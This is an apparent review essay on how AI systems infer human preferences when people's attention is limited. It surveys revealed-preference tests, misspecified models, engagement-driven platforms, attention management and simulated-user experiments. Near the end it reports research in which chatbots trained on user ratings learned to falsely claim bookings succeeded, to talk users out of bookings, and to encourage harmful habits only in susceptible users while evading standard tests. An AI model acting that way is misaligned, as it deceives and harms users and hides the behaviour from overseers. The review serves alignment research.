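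"No improving attention cycles" requires her to use her attention where it saves the most. Compared with always picking the worse plan, her choices save $2.50 on one line and $29.10 on ten, or $31.60 in total. If she swapped her two levels of care, she would save $2.91 and $25.00, or $27.91, so she passes this test too. Someone who checked carefully for one line and carelessly for ten could gain $3.69 by swapping, and so would fail. The observer doesn't need to know how much effort each level of care takes, only that it takes the same effort in both settings, because then swapping takes no extra effort overall.

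The original test takes rewards as given and checks whether some cost of attention explains the choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats the rewards as unknown too and solves the inequalities for them. The inequalities rarely have only one solution, so the result is a set of possible rewards that all explain the data equally well. If the phone user values headline prices at face value, her choices imply that she minds a dollar of fee as much as $0.76 to $2.67 of headline price. She must mind the fee, because otherwise she would have no reason to pick Y more often when there was one.

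But the method works only if she sometimes notices the fee. If she had picked X every time, her choices would fit any value of w from zero to 1.33, so we couldn't tell whether she didn't care about the fee or never noticed it.

A person who values nothing, and for whom attention is free, also passes both conditions. Krishnamurthy excludes this case by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin, but warns that the test reveals little when rewards and attention costs are both unknown, because arbitrary choices of the two can satisfy it. Knowing one helps to recover the other. If the rewards in the table are known, the extra care she takes over ten lines must cost her between $0.41 and $4.10.

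Measuring time can help in the other direction. Krishnamurthy extends the test to people who gather evidence until they are ready to decide. In one version, the only drawback of gathering more evidence is the average time it takes, which an observer can record. If that were true of the user, and she spent two more minutes on the ten-line decision, saving a dollar would be worth between about half a minute and five minutes to her.

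Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) showed that the attention condition is a special case of a consistency test that economists have long applied to shoppers on a budget, with ways of paying attention in place of baskets of goods. In an earlier version of their paper, Caplin and Dean (2014) collected the necessary data in laboratory experiments and found some evidence that, in simple cases, people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts.

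The data are harder to get outside a laboratory. An assistant with a complete price list can check whether there was a fee, but a developer asking judges which essay is better usually doesn't know the right answer. The calculation also relies on the user knowing how common fees are. If she wrongly thinks they are rare, she has little reason to look for them, and her false belief may look like different values in the test.

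### How much a slightly wrong human model matters

Any model of human behaviour will be at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this error can distort the inferred reward. It measures the error by the model's KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is roughly how badly the model predicts what someone with that person's true reward would do.

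In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour leads to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but the squared distance between that person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

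In an illustration by Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a learner tries to infer whether she likes low or high numbers. She picks 1, so noisy rationality implies that she likes high ones. But suppose people who like low numbers are also fixated on a thin sliver of numbers around 1. Their choices are densest there, yet the sliver is so thin that it barely affects the divergence. A learner with the correct model would conclude that she likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to coincide exactly with the choices the learner happened to observe.

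Their more hopeful result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once increasing a reward has started to make an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here c measures how sharply the log probabilities of actions curve as the reward changes, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, but the bound is on the squared error, so a divergence of 0.02 with c at 0.5 still allows the reward to be off by about 0.28.

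Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for particular biases, including false beliefs about what actions will do. These bounds are also linear, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.98 (each step's reward counts for 2% less than the last), the error in beliefs is multiplied by 25,000. Their simulations support the general pattern that more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

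Limited attention can easily violate log-concavity. If a user never notices a fee, her choices don't depend on how much she minds it, so c is zero and there is no bound. If she reads the small print only when she minds fees enough to make reading worthwhile, her probability of picking Y jumps at the point where she starts reading, which violates log-concavity.

The bound also assumes that a learner with the correct human model would find the true reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. And a developer can't check the divergence from choice data alone, however well the learned reward predicts those choices. The assistant that inferred that users valued something about X at $6 predicted their choices perfectly. But given their true reward, its human model would have predicted X 12% of the time, when they actually chose it 98% of the time, which is a large divergence of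 about 2 nats.

### Resource rationality as an assumption

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes resource rationality as a general assumption to narrow the possibilities. Designers can build this assumption into a model of a person as a prior that accounts for how long people think and how complex their mental representations are. The system can then infer a person's goals even from failed plans. The paper suggests that this prior, unlike a preference for simplicity, "may avoid" the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

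The assumption that people make good use of their limited mental resources rules out explanations in which a person wants the opposite of what she reliably chooses. Someone who wanted to pay more but reliably paid less would not be using those resources well. The assumption also helps separate not caring from not noticing. Seeing a fee in a headline takes almost no effort, so a user who picks the product anyway probably doesn't mind the fee. If the fee is on page 40 of the contract, picking the product is much weaker evidence of this. For similar reasons, the paper recommends giving more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer.

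However, resource rationality restricts the planner much more than the reward. It still allows the explanation that a person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does in every situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the same problem for unrestricted utility functions and suggests treating those that are too hard to compute as less plausible. That doesn't exclude a utility function that rewards whatever she does, because it is about as easy to compute as the behaviour itself. The system still needs assumptions about what people are likely to want.

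Even among sensible explanations of a person's behavior, caring little can look the same as finding it hard to pay attention. An independent measure of effort, such as reading time, can distinguish the two if the designer knows how burdensome that time is for the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubted this approach. They expected it to be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that explaining biases as optimal in an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. The objection has less force against a model based on the effort that attention takes today, which researchers can measure. Such a model still can't determine whether a system should serve the preferences a person acts on or those she would have after more thought.

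The assumption that people use their attention well may also be false for a particular user. Some people skip the small print out of habit, even when two minutes of reading would save them $200. A system that makes this assumption will infer that they don't mind paying the $200.

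## Formal models of systems that choose what people notice

So far, the shopping assistant has mostly observed people's choices. If it also decides what they see, a wrong model of people does more damage, because the system acts on its mistake and then learns from the behaviour that follows. This can happen even if the developer only wants to make users happy.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

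Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to make its users happy but can measure only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of chips because a guest keeps eating them, when the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

The user sees a stream of items, such as videos. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each item until she has had enough. After each item she still wants more with probability q, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. For each item she also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. Her impulsive self reacts faster, and with probability p it takes her straight to the next item before she considers leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

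While she still wants more, she gains v − W per item. Once she has had enough, she loses W on each further item, and she sits through p/(1 − p) of them on average before one fails to draw her on. This gives

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Unwanted items lengthen the session but lower the user's welfare. A change in the content therefore raises engagement but lowers welfare when it lengthens sessions overall and the harm from the extra unwanted items exceeds the gain from the wanted ones. If only p changes, each extra item lowers her welfare by exactly W. Her reflective self anticipates this when deciding whether to visit, and stays away if her average welfare would be negative.

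Here is an example with W set to 1:

| Content | p | q | v | Items per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 1.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

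If the platform makes its content much more moreish, average sessions grow from five items to eight and the user's welfare falls from 3 to 0. If it makes the content interesting for longer, sessions also grow to eight items, but her welfare rises to 4.8, so the platform can't use average session length to tell which change helped her. If the platform keeps raising moreishness, engagement climbs steadily until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, engagement always peaks where the user's welfare is zero.

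Padding harms users even when no impulse is involved, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be either more moreish, meaning that it creates a stronger impulse to keep consuming, or able to hold her interest for longer with less value per item.

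Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that draws people on may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 1.6 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. Her welfare is then highest, at 4, when p is 0.5 and she watches six items. But engagement is highest when p is about 0.87, where she watches between eleven and twelve items and gains nothing overall.

Engagement is a reasonable target if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, value, v, is always within 0.05 of 1.6, and the user consumes five items when shown the content that is best for her. Kleinberg and colleagues' bound then implies that maximising engagement leaves her at most about 0.7 worse off than showing her that content.

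The effect of a remedy also depends on the content. Suppose the platform replaces a tenth of the items with break reminders, which have no value or pull and leave her wanting as much as before. This raises her welfare from 0 to about 0.4 on the content with p at 0.75, but lowers it from 3 to about 2.4 on the content with p at 0.

### From impulse to attention

This model describes impulse rather than limited attention. The user knows everything relevant and predicts her own behaviour correctly, but can't always act on what she knows. However, p could equally be the probability that she never thinks of leaving, and the same equations would then describe a kind of inattention. The measurement problem also carries over, since time on a platform and sign-ups for Plan X both reflect what people failed to avoid as well as what they want.

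Remedies carry over less well. One line about the hidden fee helps the phone user because she acts on the fee once she notices it. Telling an impulsive user that she has watched enough may not help, because she already knows.

The limit on the harm doesn't carry over either. In the model, her welfare can't fall below zero because she knows how her visits usually turn out. If she instead underestimates by half the time she loses to unwanted items, she keeps visiting until p reaches about 0.86. At that point, she watches eleven items per visit and her true welfare is −3.

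Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a user how long she wanted to stay. If she wanted five items and watched eight, the platform can work out that p is 0.75. This method works when she knows what she wanted, but if she missed a flaw in the content, such as bad advice in a video, she may report that she wanted all of it.

### When a well-meaning adviser should leave things out

A system that understands limited attention might try to help people by showing them less. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model an adviser who chooses what information to make available and a reader who chooses how much of it to take in. The adviser cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, while the reader also cares about the effort of processing information. They prove that full information is best in every such problem if and only if there is just one issue to learn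 about. With several issues, withholding information about one can lead the reader to pay attention to the others.

*Optimal Attention Management* (2020) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. Each statement in the exam is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the squared distance between his answer and the correct one. He also loses κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after learning, where his beliefs are the probabilities he assigns to true, false and uncertain.

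If every statement were either true or false, there would be one issue, and the student could learn only how likely each statement is to be true. The teacher could not redirect the student's attention by hiding material, because the student would have nothing else to attend to.

When statements can be true, false or uncertain, the teacher can help the student by hiding some material. Suppose the three kinds are equally common and κ is 0.6. If the teacher provides everything, the student learns only whether each statement leans true or false. He splits the uncertain statements between the two groups and answers 2/3 or −2/3, for an average loss of 0.22. If the teacher instead presents about 7% of the true and false statements as uncertain, the student attends fully to the three labels, and his average loss falls to about 0.04.

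This works because the student tells two labels apart only if doing so changes his answer by at least √κ times the distance between the beliefs they produce. Telling "false" from "uncertain" changes his answer by 1. With accurate labels, the threshold is about 1.1, so he doesn't tell them apart. Making the "uncertain" label slightly unreliable brings the beliefs closer together and lowers the threshold to 1.

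The best policy depends on how costly attention is. With the three kinds of statement still equally common, the teacher should:

- reveal everything if κ is at most 0.5;
- present some true and false statements as uncertain if κ is between 0.5 and about 0.86;
- present all the uncertain statements as true, or all of them as false, if κ is between about 0.86 and 1.5;
- present some of the uncertain statements as true and the rest as false if κ is between 1.5 and 2.

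Above 2, the student ignores whatever the teacher provides. Presenting true and false statements as uncertain causes rare but large mistakes, while presenting uncertain statements as true or false causes more frequent but smaller mistakes.

The student makes better decisions but is worse off by his own measure. With κ at 0.6, his total loss, counting his effort, rises from 0.36 to 0.40. A reader who allocates attention optimally can never gain from less information, since he could have ignored the same details himself. An adviser therefore has reason to withhold information from such a reader only if it gives less weight to his effort than he does.

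The teacher must also know κ. If κ is actually 0.4, the student would have read everything and made no mistakes without the misleading labels, so they only add errors. The student must also know how the teacher assigns the labels. A student who takes "uncertain" at face value is misinformed, which raises an ethical problem that the model leaves out.

People may also misjudge how much effort attention takes them. In experiments reported in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2020), participants offered more money to make a task easier when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it should have been if they understood how much effort attention took them. If people misjudge this, an adviser might leave a reader better off even by the reader's own standards, but it would also be harder to predict how the reader would respond to what the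 adviser left out.

UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a related model with more practical advice. The adviser just recommends an action when the stakes are highest and the right choice is clear-cut, and provides full information when the stakes are moderate. This leads the reader to give more attention overall, and to focus it where his own judgment is useful. A shopping assistant could similarly just recommend a plan that is $200 cheaper, but set out the details when the difference is $20.

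### A supervisor who pays for attention

Overseers must choose what to pay attention to, and the agents they supervise adapt to that choice. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) simulates a manager who sets pay and employees who choose how hard to work. The manager is rationally inattentive, so each bit of information she uses in setting pay lowers her payoff by λ. For example, if output is high half the time and low half the time, paying a high wage for high output and a low wage for low output uses one bit. If tying pay to output raises her earnings by less than λ, she does better to ignore output and pay a flat wage.

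Mu and colleagues trained both the manager and the employees by reinforcement learning. In a single-round version, attention costs led to simpler pay schedules, which were less profitable for the manager but left the employees better off. Pay was more sensitive to the cost of attention when employees tended to choose their effort badly.

In a version with several employees and many rounds, the pay gaps between more and less able employees closed when the manager attended less to output. When she attended less to effort, employees worked harder for almost no extra pay. One plausible reason is that she had to judge their effort from their output, so each employee worked more to look good and she came to expect the extra work from everyone.

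These results come from simulated workplaces, so they are only tentative evidence that a person overseeing AI agents can't predict the effect of her inattention without considering which information she is neglecting. The employees were better off in the single-round version, but that isn't reassuring for AI oversight. The equivalent for an AI agent is more reward for the same effort, which doesn't mean that it does more of what its overseer wants.

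### Competition among AI advisers

Advisers may also have interests of their own. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) shows that a seller who must tell the truth may still be able to hide information that would put a buyer off. Consulting several advisers with different interests may protect against this.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this succeeds. Some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, must be within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world, but no single adviser has to be well aligned with the user. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

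For example, suppose the makers of Plan X and Plan Y each run an adviser. Both advisers want the user to save money, but each also gets extra utility b if she buys its own plan. The equally weighted average of their utilities is the user's utility plus b/2 whichever plan she buys, so the biases cancel and ε is zero. If there is also a Plan Z whose maker has no adviser, the average favours X and Y over Z by b/2, and ε is b/4.

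In the basic model, each adviser commits to a way of answering. The user knows how each of them answers, consults them all and then acts. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by answering differently, even by giving the answers that a perfectly aligned adviser would give. Suppose the user would make the same choices whichever adviser switched to those answers, as she would if a perfectly aligned adviser could tell her the best action. Then the switch would not raise the advisers' weighted average utility. With the right weights, this average matches the user's own utility to within ε, so she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

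Another of their theorems covers a user who chooses by noisy rationality. In each round, she honestly tells every adviser how good she thinks each option is. The theorem also assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful. Compared with the best choice she could make if she had all the information, she then loses at most

2ε + (log of the number of options)/β + estimation error

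where β is her rationality parameter and the estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weighted averages exist by having a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented the user, and 100 rewordings of it represented the advisers. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. The reduction was about 75% when the target was average human film ratings. Combinations of nine language models' opinions also matched individual survey respondents better than any one model did.

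Simple averages were much less accurate, but the theorems require only that good weights exist, so the user doesn't have to know them. A more serious limitation is that these tests measured average error, while ε is the largest error over all outcomes, which can be large even when the average is small.

### What consulting advisers costs in attention

The theorem's boundedly rational user makes errors only in her final choice. Before that, she reads every reply and draws exactly the right conclusions from it, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding assumption. With two options and ε at zero, their formula requires about 10²⁶ rounds of conversation with each adviser to guarantee a loss of at most 0.15. This is a worst-case bound, so real users might do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

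Two advisers can be enough if their biases are exactly opposed. But suppose each adviser is instead an independent attempt at alignment that is right on average but noisy. With two actions and two possible states of the world, Collina and colleagues' bound requires 254 advisers to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability, and 1,016 to bring it down to 0.05. The smaller ε improves the guarantee by 0.1, so the extra advisers are worthwhile only if consulting each one takes attention worth less than about 0.00013 to the user.

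The user needs far less attention if she evaluates all the advisers once and then consults only the best one. Collina and colleagues proved that she still does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, and this result doesn't require the assumptions about what she can learn from the conversation. She can also spread the effort of the evaluation over many decisions. In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user's results were never worse than the theory guaranteed, and adding a second adviser improved them markedly in most cases.

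But the user's evaluation has to be accurate, because the proof relies on her switching to any adviser that starts giving better advice. If she judges plans by their headline prices and misses the fees, Plan Y looks $4 more expensive than Plan X, so she won't switch to an adviser that starts recommending Y instead of X. The advisers then compete to give advice that looks good when fees are ignored.

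Competition can solve this problem if one of the advisers gains by pointing out what she missed. The adviser run by Plan Y's maker has a reason to mention Plan X's fee, and she has to read only one extra line. But if all the advisers profit from hidden fees or longer sessions, their biases point the same way and no weighted average cancels them. Consulting more of them would then take more of her attention without improving the advice.

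## Experiments with simulated people

Researchers can check whether a system has correctly inferred someone's values only if they already know those values, and with real people they usually don't. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this as a reason to simulate people, and add that experimenters can't choose which biases a real participant has. A simulated person has exactly the values and blind spots that the programmer wrote in, so researchers can measure how far the system's conclusions are from the truth. The results apply to real people only to the extent that the simulation resembles them.

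### Drivers who ignore ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulates drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road, as Ho and colleagues proposed. Here the picture is a list of objects, and its value is the reward from following the resulting plan on the real road, minus 1 for each object on the list.

A driver overtaking on a highway should include the car ahead and any car in the passing lane in her mental picture of the road, because leaving either out could cause a crash. A car parked at the roadside complicates the picture without changing her plan, so she should leave it out.

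The paper then adds habits, which may or may not be useful. A driver from North Dakota may look for ice everywhere, while a driver from southern California may hardly think of it. Each type of object has a weight, which is positive if the driver tends to notice it and negative if she tends to ignore it. The probability of each picture is proportional to

exp(value of the picture + total weight of the objects in it)

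The log odds that she notices a patch of ice therefore equal how much noticing it would improve her plan, minus 1 for the extra object, plus her weight for ice.

The simulated drivers cross a grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. They lose 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Driving on ice carries no penalty, but the car slips to one side 40% of the time. Drivers therefore lose about 4 points on average when they cross ice between two cones, and about 80 when they cross ice between two parked cars, because a crash also means they miss the 100 points for reaching the goal.

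If driving around the ice carries no penalty, a driver with no bias notices the ice between the cones about 95% of the time. A driver with a weight of −10 almost never notices it but still notices the ice between the parked cars. At −100, she misses both. The paper illustrates the same pattern in a scene with two ice patches. Drivers with a weight of −10 crossed one patch and avoided the other, while drivers with a weight of −100 crossed both and risked hitting parked cars.

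Attention-aware inverse planning infers the weights from how the driver drove. For each candidate set of weights, it multiplies the probability of each picture the driver might have had by the probability that someone with that picture would drive as she did. The sum of these products is the probability that she would drive as she did given those weights, and the method picks the weights that make it highest.

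The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers, each with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 scenes. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but was much less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a weight of −50 notices one in her path and steers around it, as a driver with a weight of +50 does. A habit that never changes what a driver does is harmless in these scenes, but it could matter in a scene with different stakes, and no one could detect it from her past driving.

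### Explaining inattention as a taste for ice

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, looks for rewards that would explain a driver's route, assuming that she knows the road. The researchers simulated 100 trips through one scene by a driver with a weight of −10 for ice. They gave the method the true penalties and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones. It could also adjust how noisy her choices were and how much she discounted the future.

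Even the best-fitting driver behaved differently from the original. The original crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because someone who enjoys driving on ice still knows that it is slippery and plans for the slip, while the inattentive driver expects to go straight.

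The researchers picked this scene to show that reward learning can fail, so the result isn't evidence of how often it fails. A more flexible reward, with a separate bonus for each square of the grid, could probably have matched the routes, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour there is a reward that fits it. But a robot that used such a reward to help the driver on another road would steer her towards ice.

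### From a grid to recorded traffic

The researchers also tested their method in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. They chose scenes in which the driver had to interact closely with other vehicles, for example by merging or changing lanes. They used one driving program, trained in advance, and hid from it whatever the simulated driver wasn't attending to, because planning from scratch for every possible picture would have been slow.

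Each driver's simplified picture of the road contained only one other vehicle. In a highway scene, a driver who saw only the vehicle ahead drove nearly as well as one who saw everything, while a driver who saw only a vehicle behind crashed. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attention, which concerned where other vehicles were relative to the driver's heading, which way they were travelling, and whether they were getting closer. The researchers reliably recovered each driver's habits from 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving.

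The experiment used real traffic but simulated drivers. The same model generated and interpreted their driving, so the test shows that the estimation works when the model is right. The drivers' picture of the road was also fixed at the start of each trip, so they could never notice a child who stepped into the road halfway through. The researchers knew the rewards and the list of possible habits in advance. Knowing the rewards removes the hardest part of the phone example, telling a user who didn't mind the fee from one who didn't notice it. The paper leaves inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on human drivers, to future work.

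### Users who forget

Memory limits raise a similar problem, because someone who has forgotten a fact acts much like someone who never noticed it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate users in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the user has to go to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, she loses each memory of having seen the object with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, the memory of a single look has an 8% chance of lasting five steps.

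The simulated users make the best decisions they can with the memories they have left. With perfect memory, they look once and go straight to the correct arm. When θ is 0.4, they stay to look several times, and at 0.7 they walk back to check again after forgetting. When θ is 1, they guess an arm without visiting the room. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that these last users didn't care which arm they reached, but they skipped the room because looking would have been a waste of time.

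Zhu and colleagues' method estimates θ as the simulated person acts. After 100 steps, its average error was below 0.01, and most of the improvement came within the first 30 steps. It helped that θ had only eleven possible values and that the method was given the maze and the form of the forgetting. Different values can still produce similar behaviour, so when θ was 0.4, the method took a while to rule out 0.6.

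They then trained an assistant that could remind the user what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her which way to go. It mostly left users alone when θ was 0.3 or less, and gave many more reminders and directions between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, where the user would probably forget a reminder at once, it relied more on directions. An assistant that knew only that some users made more mistakes could not have used that to choose between a reminder and a direction. The same choice arises with the phone plans, where the assistant can mention the fee or just recommend Plan Y.

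### When mistakes reveal values

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, as long as the learner models her irrationality correctly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, excessive optimism and short-sightedness, in small artificial worlds where the learner had to identify the true reward from 64 possibilities. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one level of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

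In the main example, a driver wants to merge into a lane that contains two slower cars, and the learner tries to work out how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver also merges there if she cares only a little, but if she cares a lot, she leaves the road to get past the car in front, and the learner can infer from this mistake that speed matters a lot to her.

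There were four possible rewards, so identifying the right one took two bits of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1.0 bit, one who planned five steps ahead revealed about 0.8, and one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing.

The same thing happens with noisy rationality. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, so a learner can't tell from her choices how much better it is. A noisily rational person takes the worse option less often when the difference is larger, so a learner that knows β can infer the difference from how often she does.

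But this advantage exists only when the irrationality makes behaviour depend more on what the person values. Missing a fact entirely makes behaviour depend less on those values, and even a perfect model of the phone user's inattention can't recover information that her choices don't contain. Short-sightedness can also hide values, since a driver who looks only three steps ahead reveals nothing about how much she cares about something ten steps away.

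### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

Chan and colleagues also found that when the learner wrongly treated an irrational person as noisily rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The learner assumes that she knew about both, so it infers that the nearer one is worth almost as much, or more.

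The measure used in the experiments partly explains why the results were so bad. It depends on how much probability the learner gives to the true reward and penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a learner that is nearly certain of the wrong answer scores much worse than one that treats every answer as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to score a system that will act on its conclusions, but it doesn't measure how much harm those actions would do.

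A learner that knew the kind of irrationality but not its exact degree usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An approximate model also worked when the learner treated a person with a fixed planning horizon as someone who discounts the future heavily, or the reverse. Later simulations by Hong and colleagues gave similar results. These findings suggest that a system could benefit from knowing that people tend to miss small print, even if it doesn't know exactly how often.

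Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. The demonstrators' bias would then be known in advance, but only if they could follow the instruction consistently.

### Options the person never noticed

While the short-sighted person overlooks consequences, other people overlook whole options, as in the consideration-set models. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

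To see how much such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from one set, and the robot assumed she had chosen from another. The researchers measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

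| What the robot got wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|
| It added options she hadn't considered, but she had considered the best one | −0.04 |
| It added options she hadn't considered, including the best one | 0.23 |
| It added the best option, which she hadn't considered, and left out some that she had | 2.06 |

In every class, the median regret was zero, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. A few were disastrous, with regret of up to 24.7. These came from the last row, where the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. The robot then concluded the opposite of her true preferences, for example that she wanted long routes through a lot of lava.

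Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose a person would choose the same route from either of two sets of routes, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Any harm from one mistake then equals the benefit from the reverse mistake. When attention is limited, the two mistakes aren't equally likely, because a robot that lists every available route will usually assume that people considered more routes than they did, and rarely fewer.

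The experiments suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the disastrous kind of error less likely. This is sensible when people compare at least two options, because the robot's set then contains something worse than what they chose. It is less reassuring for the peanut shopper, who noticed only one pack. The robot's set contains that pack and a better one, so the robot infers the reverse of her preferences even though its set includes everything she saw. Adding a third, even worse pack to the set would weaken the reversal but not correct it.

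A single overlooked option can be enough to mislead the robot. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided all the lava but never reached the goal. When she took a long route through lava, the robot treated her choice as a rejection of the safe route and learned a badly wrong reward.

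### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

In these experiments, the system only watched, but a system trained on people's approval can also change what they see and believe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for 2024 and had already had safety training.

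Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of booking. This didn't require unusually gullible users. Like the phone assistant that tries different layouts, the chatbot kept whatever led to better ratings from people who lacked a relevant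 fact.

In another setting, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and some rated replies higher if they encouraged it. This is closer to exploiting impulses than limited attention. Williams and colleagues split the users into a susceptible group, whose background notes suggested they were easily led, and an independent group that rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

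Being rare does little to protect susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the chatbot's average rating by 2.88 points. If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06 points. That gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it. A paid judge is usually safer in this respect, because the chatbot knows nothing about her and can learn only tricks that work on judges in general.

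Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. Training often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't include the kinds of users who triggered the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations like those used in training, but usually only the developer can do that.

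The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter failed to catch. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York "with this weather".

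Some of the set-up was artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and users who asked whether to try something risky, and then did, had a good experience. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, which doesn't require the failures to be common. The 2% result makes this more convincing, since only a few real users would have to reward harmful replies. The researchers also found similar behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all their users were simulated, so the results don't show how many real people would give such ratings or how easily a chatbot could recognise them.

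### The same medical facts in different words

A chatbot could also mislead people without getting any facts wrong. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where the way an AI system presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information supports. They measure the loss as the difference in expected payoff between a rational reader and a real reader given the same message.

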